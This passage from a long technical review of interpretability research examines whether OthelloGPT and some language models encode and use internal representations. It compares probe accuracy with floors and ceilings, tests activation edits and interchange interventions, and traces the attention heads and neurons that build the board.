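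The ceiling matters when comparing results across different data. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies whose true effects varied by a hidden amount. When sampling noise dominated the data, R² for a quantity that depends on the hidden variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which on its own would suggest that the representation had got worse. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, because noisier studies reveal less about the hidden variation. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises, as it does when the target depends less on the hidden variable.

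Different raw scores can therefore correspond to similar shares of the headroom. On scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, probes scored 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. They recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom, respectively. Garg also finds shares of 69% and 82% for two targets in a chemistry model, and 72% and 53% for two targets in recordings from an animal's brain.

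### The Othello board against a floor

In Othello, a probe's highest possible accuracy is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg compared the probes with three baselines that don't simulate flips. The first uses only the move number and the position of the square. The second adds details of the most recent moves, and the third also adds which player placed the disc on the square and how long ago. The third baseline therefore describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. For each baseline, Garg chose the best of several linear and nonlinear predictors. Garg ran the probes on the original OthelloGPT, using 1,000 games of random moves.

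| | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest state | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Floor: move number and position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor: with recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor: with who placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |
| Share of headroom above the richest floor, linear probe | −30% | 92% |
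| Share of headroom above the richest floor, nonlinear probe | 45% | 92% |

Garg's appendix also gives the richest floor to three decimals for linear predictors only, which makes for a like-for-like comparison with the linear probes. For relative labels, the share is

(0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.93

and for black and white it is

(0.745 − 0.762) / (1 − 0.762) = −0.07

The absolute-colour probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the activations encode flips. Conditional probing supports this, since adding the activations to the placement features lowers accuracy by 0.001 for black and white labels and raises it by 0.180 for relative labels.

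The contrast is sharper on occupied squares, where the richest floor is right only 65% of the time for relative labels. About half the board is occupied, and the linear probe gets 1.4% of all squares wrong, so even if all its errors fell on occupied squares, it would be right on about 97% of them. Most of the flips that placement misses must therefore be readable from the activations.

The nonlinear probe's 45% on black and white probably reflects the limits of Garg's probe more than those of OthelloGPT. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square and treats its accuracy as a lower bound. Li and colleagues' best two-layer probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would recover about nine tenths of the headroom above a floor of 0.80. But a nonlinear probe might compute some of the flips itself, and comparing its accuracy with a floor doesn't rule that out.

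The result also depends on which simple inputs the analyst allows. Garg acknowledges that adding rough rules for guessing flips would raise the floor, so the probe would recover a smaller share of the remaining headroom. If such rules reached 95%, for instance, the linear probe's share would be 72%. This matters because OthelloGPT might itself rely on such rules.

### Places, truth and users

Garg applied the same test to three well-known claims about language models. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that Llama-2 encodes the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events. Garg's floor predicts these coordinates and dates from short runs of letters in the name or headline. The table gives R² for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

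| Target | Floor | Probe, 7B / 70B | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

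Spelling explains much of the raw score for world places, but the probes score well above what spelling alone can achieve. The strings for New York City often contain borough names and numbers, so we can't tell from the scores whether the probes are reading a map of the city or these cues.

Marks and Tegmark reported a direction that separates true statements from false ones. On two datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicts the answer with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. Transfer between datasets is better evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons reached 97% accuracy on Spanish–English translations, where a predictor based on wording scored 49%. Probes trained on "larger than" statements did much worse on "smaller than" statements, with 7% accuracy for one model and 55% for another.

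Chen and colleagues made the third claim, that Llama-2-Chat encodes a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their main probes scored 94% to 98%, but predictions from wording alone scored 92% to 98%. Language models had written the test conversations to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't establish or rule out an internal picture of the user.

All these shares are approximate. Garg could not estimate a ceiling for the language models and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. But the floors may be too low, and a better predictor from the text would raise them and lower every share. The method also doesn't test whether a model uses what the probe finds.

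### Information that a network encodes but does not use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a chosen property could not help. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing.

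Much of this came from word vectors that another system had already learned. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted an irrelevant letter c into half the strings at random. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

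OthelloGPT started from random weights, so its representation of the board cannot have come from earlier training. The board also takes far more computation to work out than the presence of a letter, so its representation is less likely to be a by-product. These facts make it more plausible that the model uses the representation, but they don't prove it, since a one-layer Othello model encodes the board without using it for its predictions.

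A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the network's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations so that the probe could no longer detect it, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the activations.

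The table shows what happened when they did this at BERT's final layer, with all the words visible. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted correctly before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
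| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not harm the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for prediction across the six properties they tested, though six is too few to say much about the general relationship.

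BERT might still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy. This method removes only what a linear probe can read, so a network might still use the property in a nonlinear form. It can also remove other properties that correlate with the intended one, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network used the intended property.

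### How the network obtained the information

Comparing probe accuracy across layers gives a rough but sometimes misleading idea of where a network computes something. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing part-of-speech information harmed its predictions most around the third layer and at the last one, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network. Even reliably locating a computation would not show how it works. OthelloGPT could produce the same 99.6% probe accuracy by applying one general rule for flips to every square or by combining thousands of special cases.

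## Interventions: does the model use the board it encodes?

Researchers test whether OthelloGPT's predictions depend on the board encoded in its activations by changing that board during a run and checking the predicted moves. They take a real game that leads to a board B and choose an altered board B′, which usually differs from B on one square. While the network processes the unchanged move list, they edit its activations so that a probe reads B′ instead of B. The network's top moves should then be the legal moves of B′ if it computes its predictions from the encoded board, or still the legal moves of B if the encoded board is only a by-product.

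### Counting the errors

Li and colleagues score an edit with their stricter test, which compares the network's N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves of B′. The score is the number of illegal moves among those N moves (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from them (false negatives).

In the opening used to explain the rules, White can legally play C4, C6 or E6 after Black plays C5. If an edit changes the disc on D5 from black to white, White has discs on D5 and E4, and the legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, so N is 5. C6 is no longer legal because the disc between it and E4 is now white. The table scores three invented lists of predictions.

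| Edit | Five highest-ranked moves | False positives | False negatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B4, C4, C6, E6, F6 | B4, C6, F6 | B5, D3, F5 | 6 |
| Partly successful | B5, C4, C6, D3, E6 | C6 | F5 | 2 |
| Fully successful | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 | none | none | 0 |

The first row is the null intervention, which scores the unedited network against the altered board. This baseline is necessary because many moves stay legal when one square changes, so even an ineffective edit gets some moves right.

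Every illegal move in the list of N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at least 95% of the edited runs have no errors.

No legal game can reach the altered board in this example. Black's first move always flips one disc, which leaves four black discs and one white, but the altered board has three black and two white. Boards like this are a useful test because the network cannot have learned their legal moves from any game.

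### Gradient edits

Li and colleagues edited the board with their two-layer probes. They held the probes' weights fixed and adjusted the activation x:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L is its cross-entropy loss with B′ as the target, and α is the step size. Each step brings the probe's output closer to the altered board. Li and colleagues edited only the activation at the latest move. They edited it at a chosen layer, let the network compute the next layer, and edited again, repeating this through the last layer.

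They tested 1,000 altered boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Starting after layer 3 worked best.

| Altered boards | Errors with no edit | Errors after gradient edits |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The results on unreachable boards suggest that the network's later layers apply something close to the general rule for legal moves to whatever board the activations encode. These results are hard to explain if the network only associates positions seen in training with the moves that followed them.

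A single activation encodes all 64 squares, so changing one square could disturb others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the other 63 squares, using nine penalty weights. The error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, so the penalty gave no clear benefit.

### Latent saliency maps

The same edits can show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed the encoded state of each square s in turn and recorded how far the probability of a chosen move fell:

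S(s) = p₀ − p(s)

Here p₀ is the move's probability before the edit and p(s) is its probability after it. Colouring the board by these values gives a latent saliency map. For the network trained on random games, the high values were almost always on the squares that made the move legal. The network trained on championship games also gave high values to many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

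These maps can miss discs that matter. Suppose a player moves to C2, with opposing discs on C3 and C4 and the player's own disc on C5. If C4 changes hands, the move still outflanks C3 and is legal. If C3 changes hands, the move outflanks nothing in that line. Li and colleagues found that only the first flipped disc in a line stood out. When a move flips discs along two lines, changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal, so the map may give low values to the discs in both. A low value means that changing that square alone has little effect on the prediction.

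### Adding a single vector

The linear probe for mine, yours and empty allows a simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added one of its directions to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α w

Here w is the probe's direction for the desired state of one square, and α sets the strength of the edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, the edit adds the "mine" direction for its square at every layer. To erase a disc, it adds the "empty" direction. The table gives average errors over 1,000 test cases.

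| Method | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Null intervention | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient edit | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Vector addition | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The two methods work about equally well for flipping, but vector addition is stronger evidence. A gradient edit can change the activation in any of its 512 dimensions, so it might produce an unusual pattern that happens to alter both the probe's output and the predictions. Vector addition uses a direction fixed in advance by a probe trained only to read the board, so only the strength and the choice of layers can be tuned. Its success also supports the relative labels, since adding the probe's ownership directions changes the network's predictions as expected.

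Erasing a disc nearly always creates an unfamiliar position. If neither player has forfeited a turn, Black always moves with an even number of discs on the board and White with an odd number, and erasing one disc breaks this pattern. The model's predictions still follow the altered board almost perfectly.

Other edits also suggest that the model uses the board it encodes. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports near-perfect results from edits that use linear probe directions. Edits with tensor product probes also work, but subtracting the "just flipped" direction has a weaker effect.

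### Where in the network an edit works

Nanda and colleagues found that vector addition fails if they apply it at too few layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information about the original board that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Alternatively, later layers may undo the change, as other researchers have observed in language models after an intervention.

When Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 in the encoded board, the next layer restored its original colour. The change persisted when they repeated the edit at later layers. This apparent repair could happen without a dedicated mechanism, because the edit changes only the activation at the latest move. Attention heads in later layers can still read unedited activations from earlier moves and write the original board back in.

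The number of layers edited is also hard to separate from the size of the edit. Adding the same vector at five layers leaves five copies of it in the residual stream, so editing fewer layers at the same strength makes the total edit smaller.

A single edit can work if it is made at the right layer. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained an 8-layer transformer on random Othello games. They calculated the smallest change that would make a linear probe read the altered board and applied it at one layer, trying several strengths. The edit worked best after layer 3, where Li and colleagues' gradient edits also worked best, and failed after layer 5 or later.

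Brodjian and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers so that each position could read only itself. Restricting layers 6 and 7 raised the average prediction loss by only 0.013 nats (units of log-probability), from about 2.03. Extending the restriction to layer 5 raised the loss by 0.076, and extending it to layer 4 or earlier raised it by more than 0.258. The network has therefore gathered most of what it needs from the move list by about layer 4, and its last layers compute the legal moves from the current position alone. An edit can come too early, when it competes with layers that are still working out the board, or too late, after the network has begun turning the board into moves.

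Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a similar pattern with a different test. They took two possible next moves in a game, ran the network on one, and edited one layer so that it encoded the board after the other. They then compared the edited logits with those from an unedited run on the other move, averaging over 50 games. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the linear probe was right on 99.5% of squares there. As with BERT, high probe accuracy at a layer does not mean the network uses the information there.

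Hazineh and colleagues suggest that OthelloGPT may rely on surface statistics late in the game. But Nanda and colleagues' edits after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the encoded board continues to affect predictions, at least when an edit covers enough layers.

### Smaller models

Hazineh and colleagues also trained Othello models with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models, but editing the encoded board did not change their predictions to match. A model with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the full-sized one.

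The one-layer model encodes the board, but its output does not depend on that encoding in the expected way. This is partly because the activation after its only layer goes straight to the final matrix, which computes a weighted sum for each move. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of discs, such as an opposing disc followed by one's own, and a weighted sum of separate squares cannot check these combinations. The same limit applies to edits made after the last layer of a larger model. The result shows that the model does not use the board after the layer, but leaves open whether the MLP uses a partial version of it within the layer.

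### Boards that probes can read but not edit

An edit can also fail when the network does use the information. Brodjian and colleagues showed this by changing the rules of Othello and training the same kind of transformer on each version. In one variant, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, and outflanked discs still flip. Two other variants remove flipping, one with this placement rule and one with the standard rule.

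They compared three kinds of edit: the smallest change that produces the desired linear probe output, Li's gradient method, and an inverse map. The inverse map is a small network trained to predict the activation from the board, and its output replaces the whole activation at one layer. Their score runs from −1, where the predictions on the affected squares match the original board, to +1, where they match the altered one. The table also gives the share of errors that a linear probe removes compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

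| Rules | Errors removed, probe on network | Errors removed, probe on move list | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 97.5% | 79.2% | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 94.7% | 88.8% | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 98.8% | 98.8% | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 100% | 100% | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

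Some of the scores for adjacent placement vary considerably between training runs, but the linear and gradient edits never succeed on those games.

The game's rules can explain the last row. With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. The network therefore doesn't need to represent colour separately from whether the square is occupied, and an edit may have no colour to change.

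The game with adjacent placement and no flips is more informative. Legal moves there still depend on who owns each disc, so the network must use ownership somehow, yet edits based on probes fail. Brodjian and colleagues succeeded with the inverse map, scoring +0.86, when they fitted it only to the stage of the game where they made the edit. The map also worked at nearby moves by the same player, but it failed when the other player was to move.

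One possible reason is that a disc's owner never changes in this game, so the network can look it up in the move history instead of relying on a stored board. Brodjian and colleagues tested something close to this by editing the activations at both the current move and the move that placed the disc. This raised the inverse map's score to +0.40, but the probe-based edits still failed.

These results strengthen the case that the network uses the board it encodes in standard Othello, because they show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee a successful edit. They also make failed edits hard to interpret, since a failure may mean that the network doesn't use the information, or only that the edit didn't change the form of it that the network uses.

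*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) warns of the same mismatch in language models. Its alternative avoids probes and adjusts the activations directly to make one continuation more likely and another less likely. This is useful for controlling a model but would not test whether OthelloGPT uses its encoded board, because an edit chosen to produce certain moves could do so without changing that board.

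### Controls for the size of an edit

A large enough change to an activation will alter almost any network's output, so a successful edit should be compared with an arbitrary edit of the same size. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) made this comparison in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, using a 12-layer transformer trained on the moves of 94 million chess games. They removed a piece, usually the one the model was about to move, from the encoded board by subtracting the linear probe's direction for that piece on that square. They made the edit half as long as the layer-normalised activation. Much smaller edits had little effect, and edits about ten times larger produced nonsense.

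The score for each edit was the total probability the model gave to legal moves. Without an edit, the model gave 99.7% of its probability to moves that were legal on the real board and 41% to moves that would be legal without the piece. Probe-based edits raised the second figure to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's direction, so the direction of the edit must account for most of its effect. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labels, barely improved on the 41%.

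This test is more lenient than the Othello error count. When a piece disappears, most moves by the other pieces remain legal, so the model could score well by avoiding the missing piece's square, without finding any moves that the removal made possible. In Othello, the network often has to include moves that were illegal before the edit.

Davis and colleagues also give an example that is harder to explain this way, because editing Black's pawns changed the predictions for White's. After White advances the e-pawn and Black the d-pawn, two squares each, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to White's pawn capturing Black's. They edited four squares so that the encoded board had Black's e-pawn advanced instead, which leaves White's e-pawn with no legal move. The model then gave almost no probability to moving the e-pawn and 76% to moving White's d-pawn.

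The right edit size may also depend on the length of the game. Davis and Sukthankar's earlier work on a chess model, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (2025), found that edits should shrink exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output valid.

### Swapping activations between games

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a real run of the model, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the size of the edit. It is part of causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021. Brodjian and colleagues describe the framework as a way to test whether interventions on a network's internal representations correspond to interventions on the variables of a simpler causal model.

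For Othello, the simpler model could be a program that works out the board and then lists the legal moves. Take one game where the disc on D5 is the opponent's and another where it belongs to the player to move. Let x₁ and x₂ be their activations at the same layer, and let w be a direction of length one that supposedly encodes who owns D5. The swap is

x′ = x₁ + (w·x₂ − w·x₁) w

The first game's activation now has the second game's value along w and is otherwise unchanged. If w encodes the owner of D5 and nothing else, the network should predict the legal moves of the first board with only that disc's owner changed. When the disc has the same owner in both games, the swap should not change the predictions.

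This intervention is stricter than adding a vector of adjustable strength because it sets the value along w to one the network produces in normal play. The complete activation may still be abnormal, since the resulting board may be one that no game reaches.

Researchers often don't know the right direction beforehand. Distributed alignment search, a later method from Geiger and colleagues, learns a direction or a larger subspace where the swaps give the results that the simpler model predicts. But Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that the search can find a subspace that works through a pathway the network does not normally use.

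Suppose, for example, that every normal activation consists of three numbers, (m, 0, m), where m is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The next layer computes twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always zero in normal runs, so the output equals the third.

Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, from a game where m is +1 into a game where m is −1 changes the activation from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, as it would be if the disc belonged to the other player, but the third number has not changed. The first number varies with ownership but does not affect the output, and the swap used that variation to activate the second number, which affects the output but is normally inactive.

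In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from the experiments' training and evaluation methods. The arithmetic in the example is not in doubt, but the two groups disagree about how often illusions occur and what should count as one.

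The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem than a search for successful swaps. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, and a number that is always zero does not help with that, whereas a search for swaps can succeed by using such a number if changing it affects the output. Still, a probe's direction can include parts that the network does not normally use, and a successful edit does not show which parts changed the output. To find out, researchers have to trace which components write and read the direction in unedited games.

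## Circuit tracing: how the moves become a board

OthelloGPT has 8 layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network cannot replay the game one move per layer. Attention adds another limit, because a head can read only what earlier layers wrote at previous moves. If the network finishes every board by the end of layer 5, only the heads in layers 6 and 7 can read a finished earlier board, and by then the current board is finished too. The network therefore has to build each board from unfinished versions of the boards before it.

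The table shows how far this work has progressed after each layer. The board accuracies and the shares of heads come from Hazineh and colleagues, who trained their own 8-layer network. The F1 scores come from Nanda and colleagues, whose probe on the original network detects which discs the latest move flipped. Their flip scores, like their board scores, probably refer to the activations after each layer.

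| After layer | Squares read correctly | F1 for flipped discs | Heads that read only one player's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 74.8 | 63% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 85.8 | 75% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 91.6 | 100% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.8 | 99% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 96.4 | 87% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 97.1 | 87% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 96.8 | 22% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 96.3 | 27% |

Each layer from 1 to 5 removes 41% to 47% of the errors that the previous layer left, and then accuracy stops rising. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports the same plateau for OthelloGPT, with accuracy of 99.40% after layer 5, 99.48% after layer 6 and 99.43% after layer 7.

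OthelloGPT must be working on many moves at once, because it already represents nine tenths of all squares correctly after one layer. If it replayed the game at one move per layer, its board would be correct for the first few moves and of little use after them. However, Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that in every layer the accuracy on occupied squares is high up to some point in the game and then declines.

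### Which squares are empty

The easiest thing to compute about the board is which squares are empty. A square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the move list, and is occupied from then on. The network therefore only has to track which tokens have appeared, regardless of order. Attention heads in layer 0 can do this by copying each move's token to all later positions.

Nanda and colleagues checked for this in the weights, without running the network on any game. For a move m and a head h, they multiplied the move's embedding by the head's value matrix and then by its output matrix:

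PLAYED_h(m) = Emb[m] V_h O_h

The result is the vector that the head would add to the residual stream at a later position if it gave all its attention to m. They compared this vector with the linear probe's "empty" direction for the same square, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Using one head per square, presumably the one with the strongest match, they found an average similarity of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. These heads therefore write a vector close to the opposite of "empty" for each move they read.

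This calculation leaves out the normalisation before the attention layer and doesn't show how much attention a head gives to each move in a real game, so Nanda and colleagues also measured the activations. A probe for telling empty squares from occupied ones was right 76.8% of the time before layer 0's attention heads and 98.9% of the time after them. The first figure is well above half because the stream already holds the latest move and its place in the game, which is enough to guess that central squares are full and most corners are empty. After the attention heads, and before any MLP layer has acted, the probe gets fewer than one square per board wrong on average.

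They then tested one square, A4, by changing the input. In each of 4,569 partial games containing the move A4, they replaced it with another legal move. For each head in layer 0, they projected the output onto the "empty" direction for A4, converted the result to a probability, and compared the two versions of the game. Which heads responded depended on who had played A4. Heads 3 and 6 attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and heads 0, 2 and 7 attend only to the opponent's.

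### Whose moves a head reads

These heads can separate the two players' moves without any record of colour. If nobody has forfeited a turn, the opponent made the latest move and every second move before it, and the player to move made the rest. A head that attends to every second position therefore reads one player's moves. At the next position the roles swap, and the head shifts by one move. Nanda and colleagues take this alternation as further evidence that the network builds its board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

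Hazineh and colleagues sorted every attention head in their network by what it attends to. They write that the first four layers contain only heads that attend to "my" moves or "their" moves, but in their figures 37.5% of the heads in layer 0 and 25% in layer 1 belong to neither group. The two types dominate through layer 5 and then become rare, around the layer where the board representation is complete. In their example game, heads in early layers spread their attention over the whole game, while those in later layers concentrate on recent moves. Both "my" and "their" heads also appear in a single-layer network.

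In layers 6 and 7, more than a quarter of the heads attend to the first move instead. These heads may be effectively inactive. *From States to Dynamics* describes the first position as an attention sink, which receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The activation there has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at other positions.

Maar reports that the attention patterns hardly change from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games. If so, each head computes roughly the same weighted average every time and only the vectors it averages differ, which would make the heads easy to trace. The variance is hard to judge by itself, though, because it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026, while attention spread evenly over 30 moves would give each move a weight of only 0.033.

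Heads that separate the two players can record who placed each disc, but many discs have since been flipped. Garg found that placement and other simple inputs predict the owner of only 65% of occupied squares. Nanda and colleagues' probe, applied after layer 0, gets about 9% of all squares wrong. Even if every error falls on an occupied square, the probe is right on about 83% of occupied squares. Layer 0 must therefore write some information about flips, or at least about which flips a move makes likely.

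### Carrying ownership forward

Maar proposed that the same heads also copy each square's owner from earlier positions, even for squares that nobody has played on recently. He called this the previous colour circuit. Because labels are relative to the player to move, a head that copies from an earlier position must sometimes reverse them. Just after one of my moves, it was the opponent's turn, so a disc labelled "mine" at that position is "yours" now. The table gives the conversions that follow from the rules.

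| Earlier position | Label there | Label to write now |
|---|---|---|
| After my move | mine | yours |
| After my move | yours | mine |
| After my move | just flipped | mine |
| After the opponent's move | mine | mine |
| After the opponent's move | yours | yours |
| After the opponent's move | just flipped | yours |

Maar passed the probe directions for such labels through the heads' value and output matrices and compared the results with the "mine" and "yours" directions. The ownership results largely matched his expectations. The "just flipped" direction most affected which owner the heads wrote, and different heads handled different regions of the board.

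The strong response to flips helps with the problem of unfinished boards. A disc's owner is whoever flipped it last or, if nobody has flipped it, whoever placed it. If a head gives extra weight to positions where a disc flipped and less weight to distant moves, its average will tend towards the result of the latest flip. A mistake in one earlier board then has a limited effect, because the average also includes the boards around it.

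Maar traced a case of this at layer 1, on the square D4. (He counts columns from 0, so his labels are one column lower than the ones here.) Before the attention heads acted, the residual stream encoded D4 as the opponent's. The board encoded at the previous move also had the wrong owner, but two moves before that, layer 0 had recorded that the player now to move flipped D4. After the heads acted, the label was "mine", and direct attribution to each earlier position supports the idea that they used the record of that flip.

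To test the proposal more widely, Maar kept only the average activation and the directions for mine, yours and flipped in the input to the attention layers. He then used a probe to read each square's owner from the attention output and compared the results with those from normal runs. Over 64,000 games, the two agreed on 81.8% of occupied squares. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square, and was still 76.8% when he kept only the flip direction. With only two possible labels, the results would often agree by chance, so a good deal of the heads' behaviour remains unexplained. Maar considers the circuit a rough approximation.

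A training experiment indirectly supports the idea that later positions depend on boards worked out earlier. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normal Othello transformer with a "myopic" one, in which training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve that position's own prediction. The myopic network encodes the board much less clearly. In the normal network, information computed at earlier positions generally becomes more important as the game goes on, relative to what each position computes for itself, although the measurements are noisy. Both networks have 6 layers. The myopic one trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so its less clear encoding of the board could partly reflect poorer training in general.

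### Working out the flips

The information that heads copy forward still lacks the effect of the latest move. Nanda and colleagues describe flipped discs as the difference between the previous board and the current one. To test their flip directions, in each test game they picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the flip direction for its square, which should return the disc to its previous owner. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 without the edit to 0.486 with it.

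This shows that the direction affects the predicted moves, but not that later layers read flips separately from ownership. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours", so a probe for flips can pick up part of the "yours" direction. Subtracting the flip direction may therefore change the predicted moves partly by making the disc less "yours". Maar had to remove this overlap from his own flip direction before measuring its effect on the heads.

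The components that write flips are mostly in the MLP layers. Singh and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues (2024) with the best-known example, neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421). *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from that project, traces the neuron in detail. The neuron fires when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it labels B4, C4 and D4 as yours. D4 is one of the four squares occupied from the start, which may be why the neuron does not check it.

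The case study began with a game in which the model's representation of who owned C4 was unclear after layer 0 and correct after layer 1. Layer 1's attention heads contributed 0.19 along the "C4 is mine" direction, and its MLP contributed −0.77. The neuron L1N421 accounted for about 37% of the change. The study then split this neuron's input into its sources and compared them with those in a game where B4 was still empty and the neuron stayed inactive.

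| Source of L1N421's input | B4 occupied | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Layer 0 attention | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Layer 0 MLP | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Layer 1 attention | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In the first game, the MLP's share came mainly from a layer 0 neuron that fires when the latest move is A4. That neuron and the embedding together supplied about 60% of the input. Multiplying the two percentages gives 22%, which is the share of the network's change on C4 explained by the arrival of A4 acting through L1N421. Two other neurons supplied another 30% of the MLP's contribution, and they also push several squares below A4 towards "yours".

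For the empty square, the case study identifies an inhibiting neuron, L0N377, which fires when A4 comes before B4 in the game and suppresses L1N421. If B4 came earlier, heads 1, 4 and 5 in layer 0 move that information to the current position and prevent L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire. This mechanism is plausible but incomplete. The table shows that the direct contribution of layer 0's attention also falls by 1.3 between the two games, nearly as much as the MLP's fall of 1.7, and the case study doesn't interpret this. It also doesn't trace the check on C4.

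The rule is only a good guess about Othello, because A4 might capture discs along the row or a diagonal and leave the column alone. In the case study's 50 games, the neuron did not fire in six, which were exactly the games in which B4 or C4 was empty when A4 was played. In seven of the 44 games in which it fired, at least one of the two squares belonged to the player to move, so the neuron pushed that square's label the wrong way. It was fully right in the other 37. Later layers corrected the mistakes, but in six of the seven games the affected squares did not settle on the right owner until after layer 3 or 4.

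This is one possible reason for the gradual improvement from layer to layer. Early neurons could compute rough estimates from the information available, such as which squares are occupied, and later neurons could correct them using a more accurate representation of the board.

### One neuron per line?

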